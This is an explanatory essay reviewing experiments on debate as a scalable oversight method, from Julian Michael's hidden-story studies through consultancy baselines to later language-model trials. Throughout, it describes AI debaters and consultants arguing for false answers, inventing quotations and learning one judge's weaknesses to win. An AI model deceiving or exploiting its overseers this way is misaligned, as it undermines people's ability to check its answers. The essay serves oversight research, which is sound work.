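# Julian Michael on the experimental evidence for AI debate

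## What debate is for and how Michael tests it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a human judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced the idea in 2018. They reasoned that a debater gains nothing from a false claim if its opponent can show the judge that the claim is false, so training models to win debates should also train them to avoid such claims. The method only works if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

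The wider problem is scalable oversight, which means giving an AI system reliable feedback on work its supervisor cannot check unaided. In his October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI safety researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a big report on public policy. A reader who does not understand the science behind it can tell whether it is clear and persuasive, but not whether it is right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. In a debate, a second copy of the model would look for a claim in the report that the evidence contradicts, and the reader would only have to settle that dispute.

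Michael did his main work on debate at New York University (NYU). He ran an experiment with human debaters there in 2023, then co-wrote *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) with Samuel Arnesen and David Rein. By April 2025 he headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at the data company Scale AI, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025). A copy of his homepage saved in January 2026 lists him as working on AI safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta.

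Debate is hard to test on the questions that matter most because nobody knows the answers. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks questions that experts can answer, puts a non-expert in charge, and checks whether the non-expert can reach the experts' level with an AI's help. For example, a layperson would judge a debate about the policy report, and economists would check the verdict. If the method raises non-experts to expert level, the hope is that it would also raise experts above their own level, but that is an extrapolation that sandwiching cannot test.

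### The hidden-story test

Michael's version of sandwiching creates the gap in expertise by having the debaters, but not the judge, read a short story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They used only public-domain science fiction, because nobody can guess the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge. Michael says such stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long. The team kept only hard questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that one or two sentences of the story would settle, because a debater could then win with a single quotation.

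QuALITY supplies four answers to each question. The experimenters kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and randomly assigned a debater to argue for each.

1. The judge reads the question and states a probability for each answer. In 91% of the debates this first estimate lay between 45% and 55%, so the judges really did start out ignorant.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each turn allows 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations from the story. The software marks quotations as verbatim, and they are the only thing in the debate that the judge can take on trust.
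3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or stops, and the last stated probabilities become the verdict.

Two debaters quoting 250 characters each can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Given enough rounds they could paste in the whole thing and the gap would vanish, so the turn penalty is there to keep the test honest. The judge's score is

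S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50/50 scores −1. Ignoring the penalty, 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15 and 90% on the wrong one scores −3.32, so bluffing is expensive, and a judge gets the best average by reporting exactly what he or she believes. The penalty itself is mild. A well-calibrated judge expects −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%, so even two extra points of confidence are worth the 0.05. Debaters score log₂ of the probability that the judge gives their side, with no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose would otherwise do best by losing quickly.

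The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team and six of the researchers. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their score and competed only for places on a leaderboard. No judge took two questions about the same story. This design makes the experiment clean but slow (Michael has estimated that a single human debate takes about two person-hours). The expertise involved is knowledge that anyone could acquire in half an hour of reading.

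### Consultancy, the comparison

A judge who has heard a debate will do better than a judge who has heard nothing, because quotations from the story carry information. To find out what the opponent adds, Michael and colleagues invented a condition called consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert, the consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant to the correct answer half the time and to the wrong answer the other half. The consultant gets twice a debater's character limits, so a round contains as much text and quotation as a round of debate.

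The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, but not whether the consultant is honest. The forum user habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, wondered why dishonest consultants had fooled judges only 40% of the time, when a consultant who refused to say anything should leave the judge guessing and win half the time. Michael answered that an honest consultant has every reason to talk, so a judge who meets silence picks the other answer. A dishonest consultant therefore has to argue. Consultants learned to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, and judges learned to ask for particular passages to be extended, sometimes at random, in the hope of finding something the consultant had left out.

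In the 2024 talk Michael calls consultancy the "stand in for RLHF", but the 2023 paper describes it more carefully as a worst-case variant. In both RLHF and consultancy, one person evaluates one unreliable expert with nobody to contradict it, but an RLHF model is not instructed to lie and may well be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael's group with introducing the consultancy baseline, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still uses it to simulate an RLHF signal.

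### Should the expert choose its own answer?

Experimenters assign half of all consultants to argue for a false answer. In March 2024, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger objected in *Open consultancy* that this makes consultancy, the rival to debate, needlessly weak. His alternative, open consultancy, trains the expert to be as convincing as possible and lets it choose which answer to defend, and that choice becomes the final answer.

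Roger argues that ordinary consultancy is no safer than open consultancy, even though open consultancy lets a possibly deceptive model choose which answer to defend. If the best case for the correct answer convinces this judge more than the best case for the wrong one, a model trained to convince will choose the correct answer, whatever its motives. If the wrong answer is more convincing, open consultancy fails, but the judge in ordinary consultancy does no better than chance either. When the cases are equally convincing, open consultancy can do worse, because a hostile expert can choose the wrong answer every time, while random assignment would choose it 50% of the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like that should flip a coin instead of consulting the AI. He put a probability of 0.7 on open consultancy beating both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

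The weak point is the assumption that the truth is more convincing. A commenter on the post noted that a non-expert who heard only one argument might accept a fluent case that the square root of 3 is rational, and just as readily accept one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two.

In reply, Michael agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline and said he would not want to use 50/50 consultancy to answer real questions. Its purpose was to measure what supervision contributes, which is hard to see when the expert is usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time, for example, a judge who accepts everything it says scores 90% without supervising anything. In a debate with assigned sides, a judge who pays no attention scores 50%. The judges in the 2023 debates reached 84%, which is lower than 90% but 34 points higher than they would have scored by paying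 no attention.

Starting at 90% accuracy also makes an effect harder to detect, because there is little room for improvement. A supervision method that lets the judge correct half of the wrong answers without losing any right ones would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to 95%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), detecting the first increase takes about 55 sessions per condition, and detecting the second takes about 430. The whole 2023 experiment had 413 sessions across four conditions.

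Michael also pointed out that Roger had let the model choose its answer in consultancy but not in debate. In debate training as Michael imagines it, the reward for winning also shapes the choice of answer, so the model would defend whichever answer it expected to win with against the runner-up. This would be open debate. If the model's first choice is right 90 times in 100, a judge who always defers to the model scores 90 under either open method. The methods then differ in how many of the ten errors the judge catches and how many of the 90 correct answers the judge wrongly rejects. Comparing open consultancy with assigned-side debate mixes the value of having an opponent with the value of letting the model use its own knowledge to choose an answer.

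Roger conceded that he had not considered debate as a reward signal, and suggested that the two baselines suit different papers. In his view, ordinary consultancy helps researchers who are trying to make debate work, while researchers asking how to get answers from untrusted experts should compare debate with its best alternative. He still had one doubt, about questions that need a long calculation with an unpredictable result. A debater with an assigned side has no use for an honest calculation that may contradict that side, whereas an open consultant can calculate first and then choose an answer.

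Michael has the stronger argument on the narrow question of experimental design. But Roger had also pointed out that ordinary RLHF closely resembles open consultancy, since the model produces whatever answer the rater is likely to approve. If so, a win over 50/50 consultancy shows that an opponent helps a judge deal with an expert who is lying half the time, but not whether debate would beat RLHF as laboratories practise it. Michael partly conceded this in the same reply, saying he could imagine consultancy catching up during training. In his talk seven months later, he called consultancy a "stand in for RLHF" without that qualification. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have since used open consultancy as their main baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arguing that ordinary consultancy is handicapped because the consultant is sometimes forced to defend a false answer.

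### Is judge accuracy the right measure?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think the problem is the measure. If the aim is to train honest models, the measure should be how much better an expert does by telling the truth than by lying, and the judge's accuracy is at best a proxy for that. Their substitute, the agent score difference, needs two runs of each question. If the judge assigns probability p to the expert's answer when the expert argues for the truth, and q when the expert argues for the falsehood, the score is log p − log q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the score is 0.29, which means the expert does slightly better by being honest.

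They illustrate the problem with using judge accuracy as a measure through a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have high judge accuracy without any oversight. On their measure, p and q both equal 1 and the score is zero.

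This is the same problem as in Michael's 90% example, and his 50/50 assignment already deals with it, because a judge who believes every consultant scores 50% when half the consultants are lying. Under 50/50 assignment, the average probability that the judge puts on the correct answer is half of p plus half of (1 − q), or ½ + (p − q)/2. In their calculations, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors, and their formula as written multiplies out to 2(p − q), so the two quantities rise and fall together.

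The headline figure in Michael's experiments, however, is accuracy, which records only which side of 50% the judge ends up on. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the judge sides with the consultant both times, is right once and wrong once, and scores 50%, the same as if honesty gave no advantage. The objection is sound here, but it applies much less to the data than to the headline figure, because the judges stated probabilities throughout. Neither approach solves another problem, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. The dishonest experts are people or models instructed to argue for a falsehood, and a model that deceives for its own reasons might do so differently.

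Their own trial was small, with 100 grade-school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, as the judge. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of 2. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, well below the 1.24 that the judge managed with no expert at all. A condition meant to be closer to RLHF, in which the judge reads a single argument and cannot ask questions, scored 1.23. Debate's lead over this condition was less than a sixth of its lead over consultancy. Human judges may be harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini, and those in the 2023 experiment did beat chance in consultancy. Still, most of debate's lead over consultancy in this trial came from how badly the judge did when questioning a consultant.

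## Do judges do better as debaters get stronger?

Debate is meant for models more capable than today's, so whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve matters more than how accurate they are now. Three studies tested this on the hidden-story task in 2023 and 2024. The debaters were people in the first, language models selected for persuasiveness in the second, and a model trained to win in the third. The models (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 3 and others of that generation) are long out of date, so the accuracy figures no longer measure what AI can do, but the comparison between debate and consultancy still matters.

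### People as debaters

Michael and colleagues used human experts in two of their four conditions and GPT-4 in the other two. The judges were human throughout.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
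| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true advantage could be large or negligible.

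Debates also took 68% as many rounds as consultancies. The text was only about a tenth shorter, because debaters used more of their character allowance than consultants did, but judges needed only 61% as much quotation from the story. The evidence for the difference in rounds (p < 10⁻⁴) is much stronger than for the difference in accuracy.

More surprisingly, only human debate scored better than −1, which is what a judge gets for stopping immediately at 50/50. Judges in human consultancy scored below that even though they were right about three-quarters of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of this shortfall, and the rest comes from verdicts that were confident but wrong.

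Judges were better calibrated in human debate than in human consultancy, but not well calibrated in either. On average, their final confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. Even when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new material as people did and often reused quotations. It was even worse at lying as a consultant: judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, possibly because they could spot its clumsy lies but remained somewhat suspicious even when it was honest.

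Replacing GPT-4 with people as the experts raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that debate improves with the experts' skill while consultancy gets worse. That is the pattern needed for debate to work, but neither change is statistically significant, and a test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.13. GPT-4 also differs from people in more than skill, because OpenAI had trained it to be honest and helpful.

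The error analysis supports the same conclusion. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater did not use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that they got wrong, the judge did not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The argument is that better debaters should make the first mistake less often, while better consultants should hide evidence more successfully. But these percentages represent only about 11 of 24 debates and 13 of 25 consultancies. The analysis also covers only sessions that judges got wrong, so it misses any debates that a dishonest debater lost but should have won. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 84% accuracy in debate may be due to dishonest debaters who missed a winning strategy.

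### Was it a positive result?

On the forum LessWrong, one reader called the experiment effectively a negative result. The reader was already sceptical of debate, and the effect was even smaller than they had expected. The four conditions allow several comparisons, but only one comparison of debate with consultancy was significant, and only barely. The reader also suspected that an academic group would have called any outcome promising.

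The last point is unfair, because the same group had reported in the titles of two 2022 papers that debate did not help. Michael replied in 2023 that he sincerely considered the result positive. He said consultancy was a fairly strong baseline because the expertise gap was small and a patient judge can question a consultant for as long as it takes. Human debates are expensive, so the sample was bound to be small. He confirmed that the team had not corrected for multiple tests, but said that human debate against human consultancy was the main comparison from the start.

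The small gap and the strong rival might make a real benefit look modest, but they do not strengthen the evidence for it. A better defence of the result is that it comes from a single comparison chosen in advance, which needs no correction. If the human and AI comparisons counted equally, a standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result would not meet it.

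The timing of the experiment is a bigger problem than the number of tests. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June. When the team started regular feedback sessions, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants. Some of the ten points may therefore reflect practice. The result was barely significant (p = 0.0487) in a check that allowed for differences between individual judges, but that check did not adjust for how much practice each judge had in each format.

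Michael also argued that most of the remaining errors in debate were silly mistakes. As evidence, he said that the two best judges had been right in all 36 human debates they judged. His co-author David Rein added that he and Michael were those two judges, and guessed that more careful judging could bring accuracy to 90% or more. They may be right, but they had helped design the experiment, and the best two judges in any group will look good partly by luck. The other judges were right about 80% of the time.

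So the result is positive but weak, and it is stronger evidence that debate is quicker than that it is more accurate. Michael's own position went well beyond this result. In the same reply, he described himself as coming from "debate optimism", by which he meant that debate, done right, should be a strict improvement on RLHF. He thought it was the best next step for truthfulness, but not a complete solution. The experiment could not test whether debate improves on RLHF because it had no RLHF condition, and the words "done right" make the claim hard to refute with any one failure.

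### Why the 2022 experiments found nothing

The two earlier experiments used the same kind of story and question, but let the judges see the story for a limited time. Michael was not an author of either. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right and a wrong answer in up to 500 characters each, and backed each argument with one to three passages from the story. The 194 online workers who acted as judges had 90 seconds per question. They did worst with only the story and best when they also had the selected passages. Adding the arguments did not help.

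One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose the better half of a pool of judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. When the judges had little incentive to abstain, they answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with the passages alone, a difference that was not significant.

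Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where these experiments failed. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. Their judges could ask questions. And their judges could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debate.

A fourth difference is what each experiment compared debate with. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations. The 2023 experiment tested whether two opposing experts are better than one, and had no condition with quotations alone. Both findings can be true. Debate may beat consultancy because each side reveals quotations that the other would rather hide, while the arguing itself adds little. The next two studies contain evidence on this.

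### Models selected for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and models and people as judges. Debates ran for three rounds, again with verified quotations. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time.

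For human judges, debate had the same ten-point lead over consultancy as in Michael's experiment. The lead was clearly significant when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and barely significant when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). The final human test included 953 judgments but only 47 questions per judge, so it covered a narrow range of stories.

The team varied the debaters' strength by combining four language models with different amounts of best-of-N selection. In best-of-16, for example, the debater writes 16 versions of its argument, a second model that has not read the story predicts which would most impress the judge, and only that version enters the debate. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism, which helped less. Neither the selection nor the revision used the correct answer.

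Twenty debaters made in this way then played a tournament, from which Khan and colleagues computed Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings predict how often debater 1 beats debater 2:

P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent, for instance, wins about 76% of the time. Each debater also received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, judge accuracy is how often the honest copy wins, so it depends on the gap between the model's two ratings. If better arguing raised both ratings equally, judge accuracy would stay the same.

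Almost all debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On a separate set of questions, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was also more accurate when the debaters were stronger. With consultants, however, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. In his 2024 talk, Michael took the upward trend in debate as evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape".

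He also pointed out that the comparison with consultancy is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half the consultants are defending a wrong answer, so a judge who believes 90% of them must believe at least 80% of the wrong ones, and cannot be more than 60% accurate. As consultants become more persuasive and the judge's agreement approaches 100%, accuracy must fall towards 50%. A debate judge cannot fail in this way, because believing one debater means rejecting the other. The AI judge did fail in consultancy, but a more sceptical judge might not, and the human judges were right 78% of the time. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy with human judges is therefore safer to rely on than its 22-point lead with the AI judge.

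The upward trend in debate also has weaknesses, though it does not depend on how gullible the judge was with consultants. The choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, and weaker models were more likely to invent quotations or offer very short ones. Some of the apparent skill in argument may therefore be skill in quoting accurately. Arnesen and colleagues also consider the trend's direction ambiguous among GPT-4-level models, which are the ones that matter for predicting what stronger models would do. The debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this with better prompts and more tempting wrong answers, but they warn that models trained to be honest may not show how debate would work with deceptive ones.

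Two other results are relevant to the 2022 puzzle. Human judges were exactly as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they could question the debaters, which counts against the idea that asking questions made the difference in 2023. The team also ran some debates in which models could only quote and others in which they could only argue. The model judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone. Free text gave the dishonest debater room to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people. The result suggests that much of debate's value on this task comes from the quotations.

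### A model trained to win

Unlike best-of-N, which only selects among things a model would have said anyway, training changes what the model says and could teach it tricks that fool the judge. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge was gullible even before any consultancy training, siding with the consultant 72% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the judge on about 1,600 debate and consultancy transcripts labelled with human judges' verdicts and confidence, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

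They then trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to debate. After learning from existing transcripts, it practised as follows:

1. The model debates a copy of itself over two turns. On each of its turns, one side writes two alternative speeches, so the debate branches into four versions.
2. The judge states its confidence in that side at the end of each version. The reward for a speech is the average over the versions that contain it.
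3. Training makes the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward.

The usual form of this training, direct preference optimisation, uses only which of two speeches was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. They trained the model to prefer speech 1 with probability σ(7(r₁ − r₂)), where σ is the logistic function and r₁ and r₂ are the speeches' rewards, calculated without using the correct answer. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%, while 0.80 and 0.79 give only 52%, so the model learns little from near-ties.

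By the end of training, the model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy had risen by about 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶). Since the debater became much stronger but the judge only slightly more accurate, most of what the debater learned must have helped it about as much when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. Still, an earlier attempt to train debaters at the AI company Anthropic had found no significant gain in accuracy. Training consultants made them more persuasive but had no clear effect on judge accuracy.

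The study also introduced two tougher versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately and averages the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants side by side, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over the stages of training. "Harder" questions are the roughly one third that the debate model would have answered wrong before it practiced against itself.

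| Method | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, but it beat the strongest of these baselines by only two. In that baseline, the judge reads a case for each answer side by side. Nearly all of the two-point lead comes from the harder questions, where a supervision method is most useful.

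Refutation seems to have contributed little, although it is central to the theory behind debate. The judge was just as accurate when each debater gave a single speech and nobody could reply. This also weakens the idea that longer debates explain the success of 2023, although a competitive human debater may be much better at rebuttal than a small language model. The only remaining explanation from Michael and colleagues is that their judges could not see the story.

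Training against an opponent did matter. With one speech per side, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. In the second half of training, the judge was still more accurate with every version of the debate model than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. Debate training nearly doubled how much the model quoted in its speeches, whereas the consultant came to quote less and repeat itself more. The debaters' improvement also carried over to a GPT-4o judge they had not been trained with, while much of the consultants' improvement did not. A consultant can apparently win by learning one judge's weaknesses, and an opponent makes that harder.

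In his talk, Michael said that debate was "the only oversight protocol that had a significant positive result" as the experts became stronger. This is accurate, but he said he had no time to cover the extra consultancy baselines, so the audience did not hear that double consultancy came within two points of debate.

### Strong debaters and hard tasks

Michael's boldest conclusion in that talk came from the 2023 experiment, which he said was evidence that with strong enough debaters "we really should be using debate for hard tasks". He immediately added that the evidence came from only one domain.

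The later studies support his case. Debate beat ordinary consultancy in both experiments with human judges, and it kept improving when models were selected or trained to win, although one might have expected a method that rewards persuasion to fail then. But the three studies are not independent, because they draw on the same set of reading questions, and Arnesen and colleagues trained both their judge and their debaters on transcripts from the other two.

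The questions are also hard for the judge only because the judge hasn't read the story. Someone who has read it can answer about nine in ten of them. Two opposing debaters are well suited to filling that gap, because each has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. This supports using debate instead of a single advocate when a trusted document contains the answer and the judge has no time to read it. It is much weaker evidence for using debate on questions that are hard because the reasoning is difficult.

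Michael said in 2023 that debate still needed tests with harder questions, stronger judges and stronger debaters. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They also note that a stronger model may know things it cannot easily cite from any source, in which case even an honest debater would have nothing to quote.

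## Does debate help when nothing is hidden from the judge?

In the hidden-story experiments, the judge can't read the story, so almost any accurate quotation from it helps. People who supervise very capable AI systems will often face a different problem, where they can see every line of a proof or program but still don't know whether it is right. To imitate this, researchers show the judge and the debaters the same material and use debaters that are more capable than the judge.

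This capability gap is a harder test. Debaters can't win by quoting a sentence that settles the matter, so the judge has to follow an argument and decide whether it is sound. Debate also has to improve on what the judge can do alone. Someone who hasn't read a story gets about half of two-choice questions about it right, but a judge might get 75% of a set of mathematics questions right without help. Debate can lower that score, because a persuasive case for a wrong answer can talk the judge out of a correct one.

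Michael pointed in 2023 to his group's dataset GPQA for harder questions and larger gaps in expertise. Specialists wrote its very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that people would not find the answers through a web search.

### Better than consultancy, but not clearly better than no help

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the earlier experiments. Five "closed" tasks, which hid nothing, covered exam questions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA. The ninth task combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four language models of different strengths served as judges.

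On the closed tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The comparison with the same judge answering alone came out differently:

| Judge | Strength relative to the debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Same model | Worse |

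Kenton and colleagues rely mostly on the two middle rows because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate helped slightly or not at all. The one positive result had a p-value of 0.037, which would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge, because a gullible judge may do worse with a consultant than alone. Suppose a judge would get 75% of questions right alone but only 50% after hearing a consultant. If the judge also got 75% right after a debate, debate would beat consultancy by 25 percentage points, even though the judge did no better than alone.

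In his October 2024 talk, Michael said that DeepMind "didn't get positive results for debate" on closed-book tasks such as GPQA and MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. This is a fair summary of how debate compared with the judge alone, but it omits that debate beat consultancy, which he had presented earlier in the talk as the baseline for measuring progress. The comparison with the judge alone is still more useful, because debaters are unnecessary if the judge does as well without them.

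Debate looks somewhat more promising as a source of training rewards. Kenton and colleagues also tested the model defending the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 84% of the closed questions. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent defended the other answer, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected more correct answers. Because there were 84 correct answers for every 16 wrong ones, a judge had to catch about five more percentage points of the wrong answers to make up for each point lost on the correct ones. On the closed tasks, the best judge was about as accurate overall as in open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate.

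The judges' mistakes suggest why the debates didn't help more. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge arguments, and they suggest fine-tuning the judges.

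### Weak models or a weak method?

Khan's team had the same difficulty before it chose to use stories hidden from the judge. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than a single model on nine of ten question sets. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on tasks such as MMLU. On GPQA, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

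Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, later explained that a debate mostly added noise when the model could already answer the question, and that when it couldn't, the debaters couldn't produce valid arguments either. He didn't consider this strong evidence against debate, because the team hadn't trained any models and moved on after a few weeks. He wanted to see whether debates by GPT-5, once it existed, would raise GPT-4's accuracy as a judge on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4. If they didn't, he would think less of the method.

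In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), Charlie George, who worked at the AI company Elicit, tried fine-tuning the judge. He took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. He fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, he fine-tuned a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 new questions.

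| Judge | Blind | Debaters the same model as the judge | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

Fine-tuning was essential, because without it GPT-3.5 was less accurate with any of the debaters than the blind judge was without a debate. GPT-3.5 is also a clearer case than GPT-4o mini of a weak judge learning from stronger debaters. Debates between copies of GPT-3.5 barely helped it, while debates between copies of GPT-4o mini gave that judge about three-quarters of the gain it got from ordinary GPT-4o debaters. The best debates closed a little more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and a blind GPT-4o judge, which scored 79.8%.

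George also found that accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo rating, as in Khan's experiment. In a comment on George's post, Michael worried that this trend might have little to do with skill. George had trained the judge on debates between GPT-4o debaters, so the judge could make more mistakes on debates between weaker models because they were less like its training debates. Michael admitted that the Elo ratings were harder to explain this way. Best-of-4 selection had not raised the debaters' ratings, however, and he would have found the results much stronger if it had.

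George replied that the difference in rating between the ordinary and best-of-4 debaters was not statistically significant. He also said that the ratings stay roughly the same with an untrained judge, which can't be influenced by familiarity with training debates. One could therefore train a separate judge for each debater, plot its accuracy against ratings from an untrained judge, and get roughly the same graph. The untrained judge's ratings answer the worry about ratings, but George gave no figures for separately trained judges, so the claim about accuracy is only a prediction.

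The method also failed in two other trials. On GPQA, it gave no gain without fine-tuning, and the dataset had too few questions to fine-tune on. George also trained judges on debates of mixed quality, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o. The judges did not benefit, and he presumed they had learned to ignore the debates. In his talk, Michael called George's results "very preliminary" and said debate needed more evidence.

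### A critic that may agree

By 2026, much stronger models were available. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, using 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. Their format differs from Michael's:

1. A proposer writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it.
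3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds, speaking simultaneously.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

Debate was compared with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The judge could see the problem and the solution in every condition. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution for itself, with the consultancy figure first and the debate figure second.

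| Task | Debater / judge | Solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
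| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

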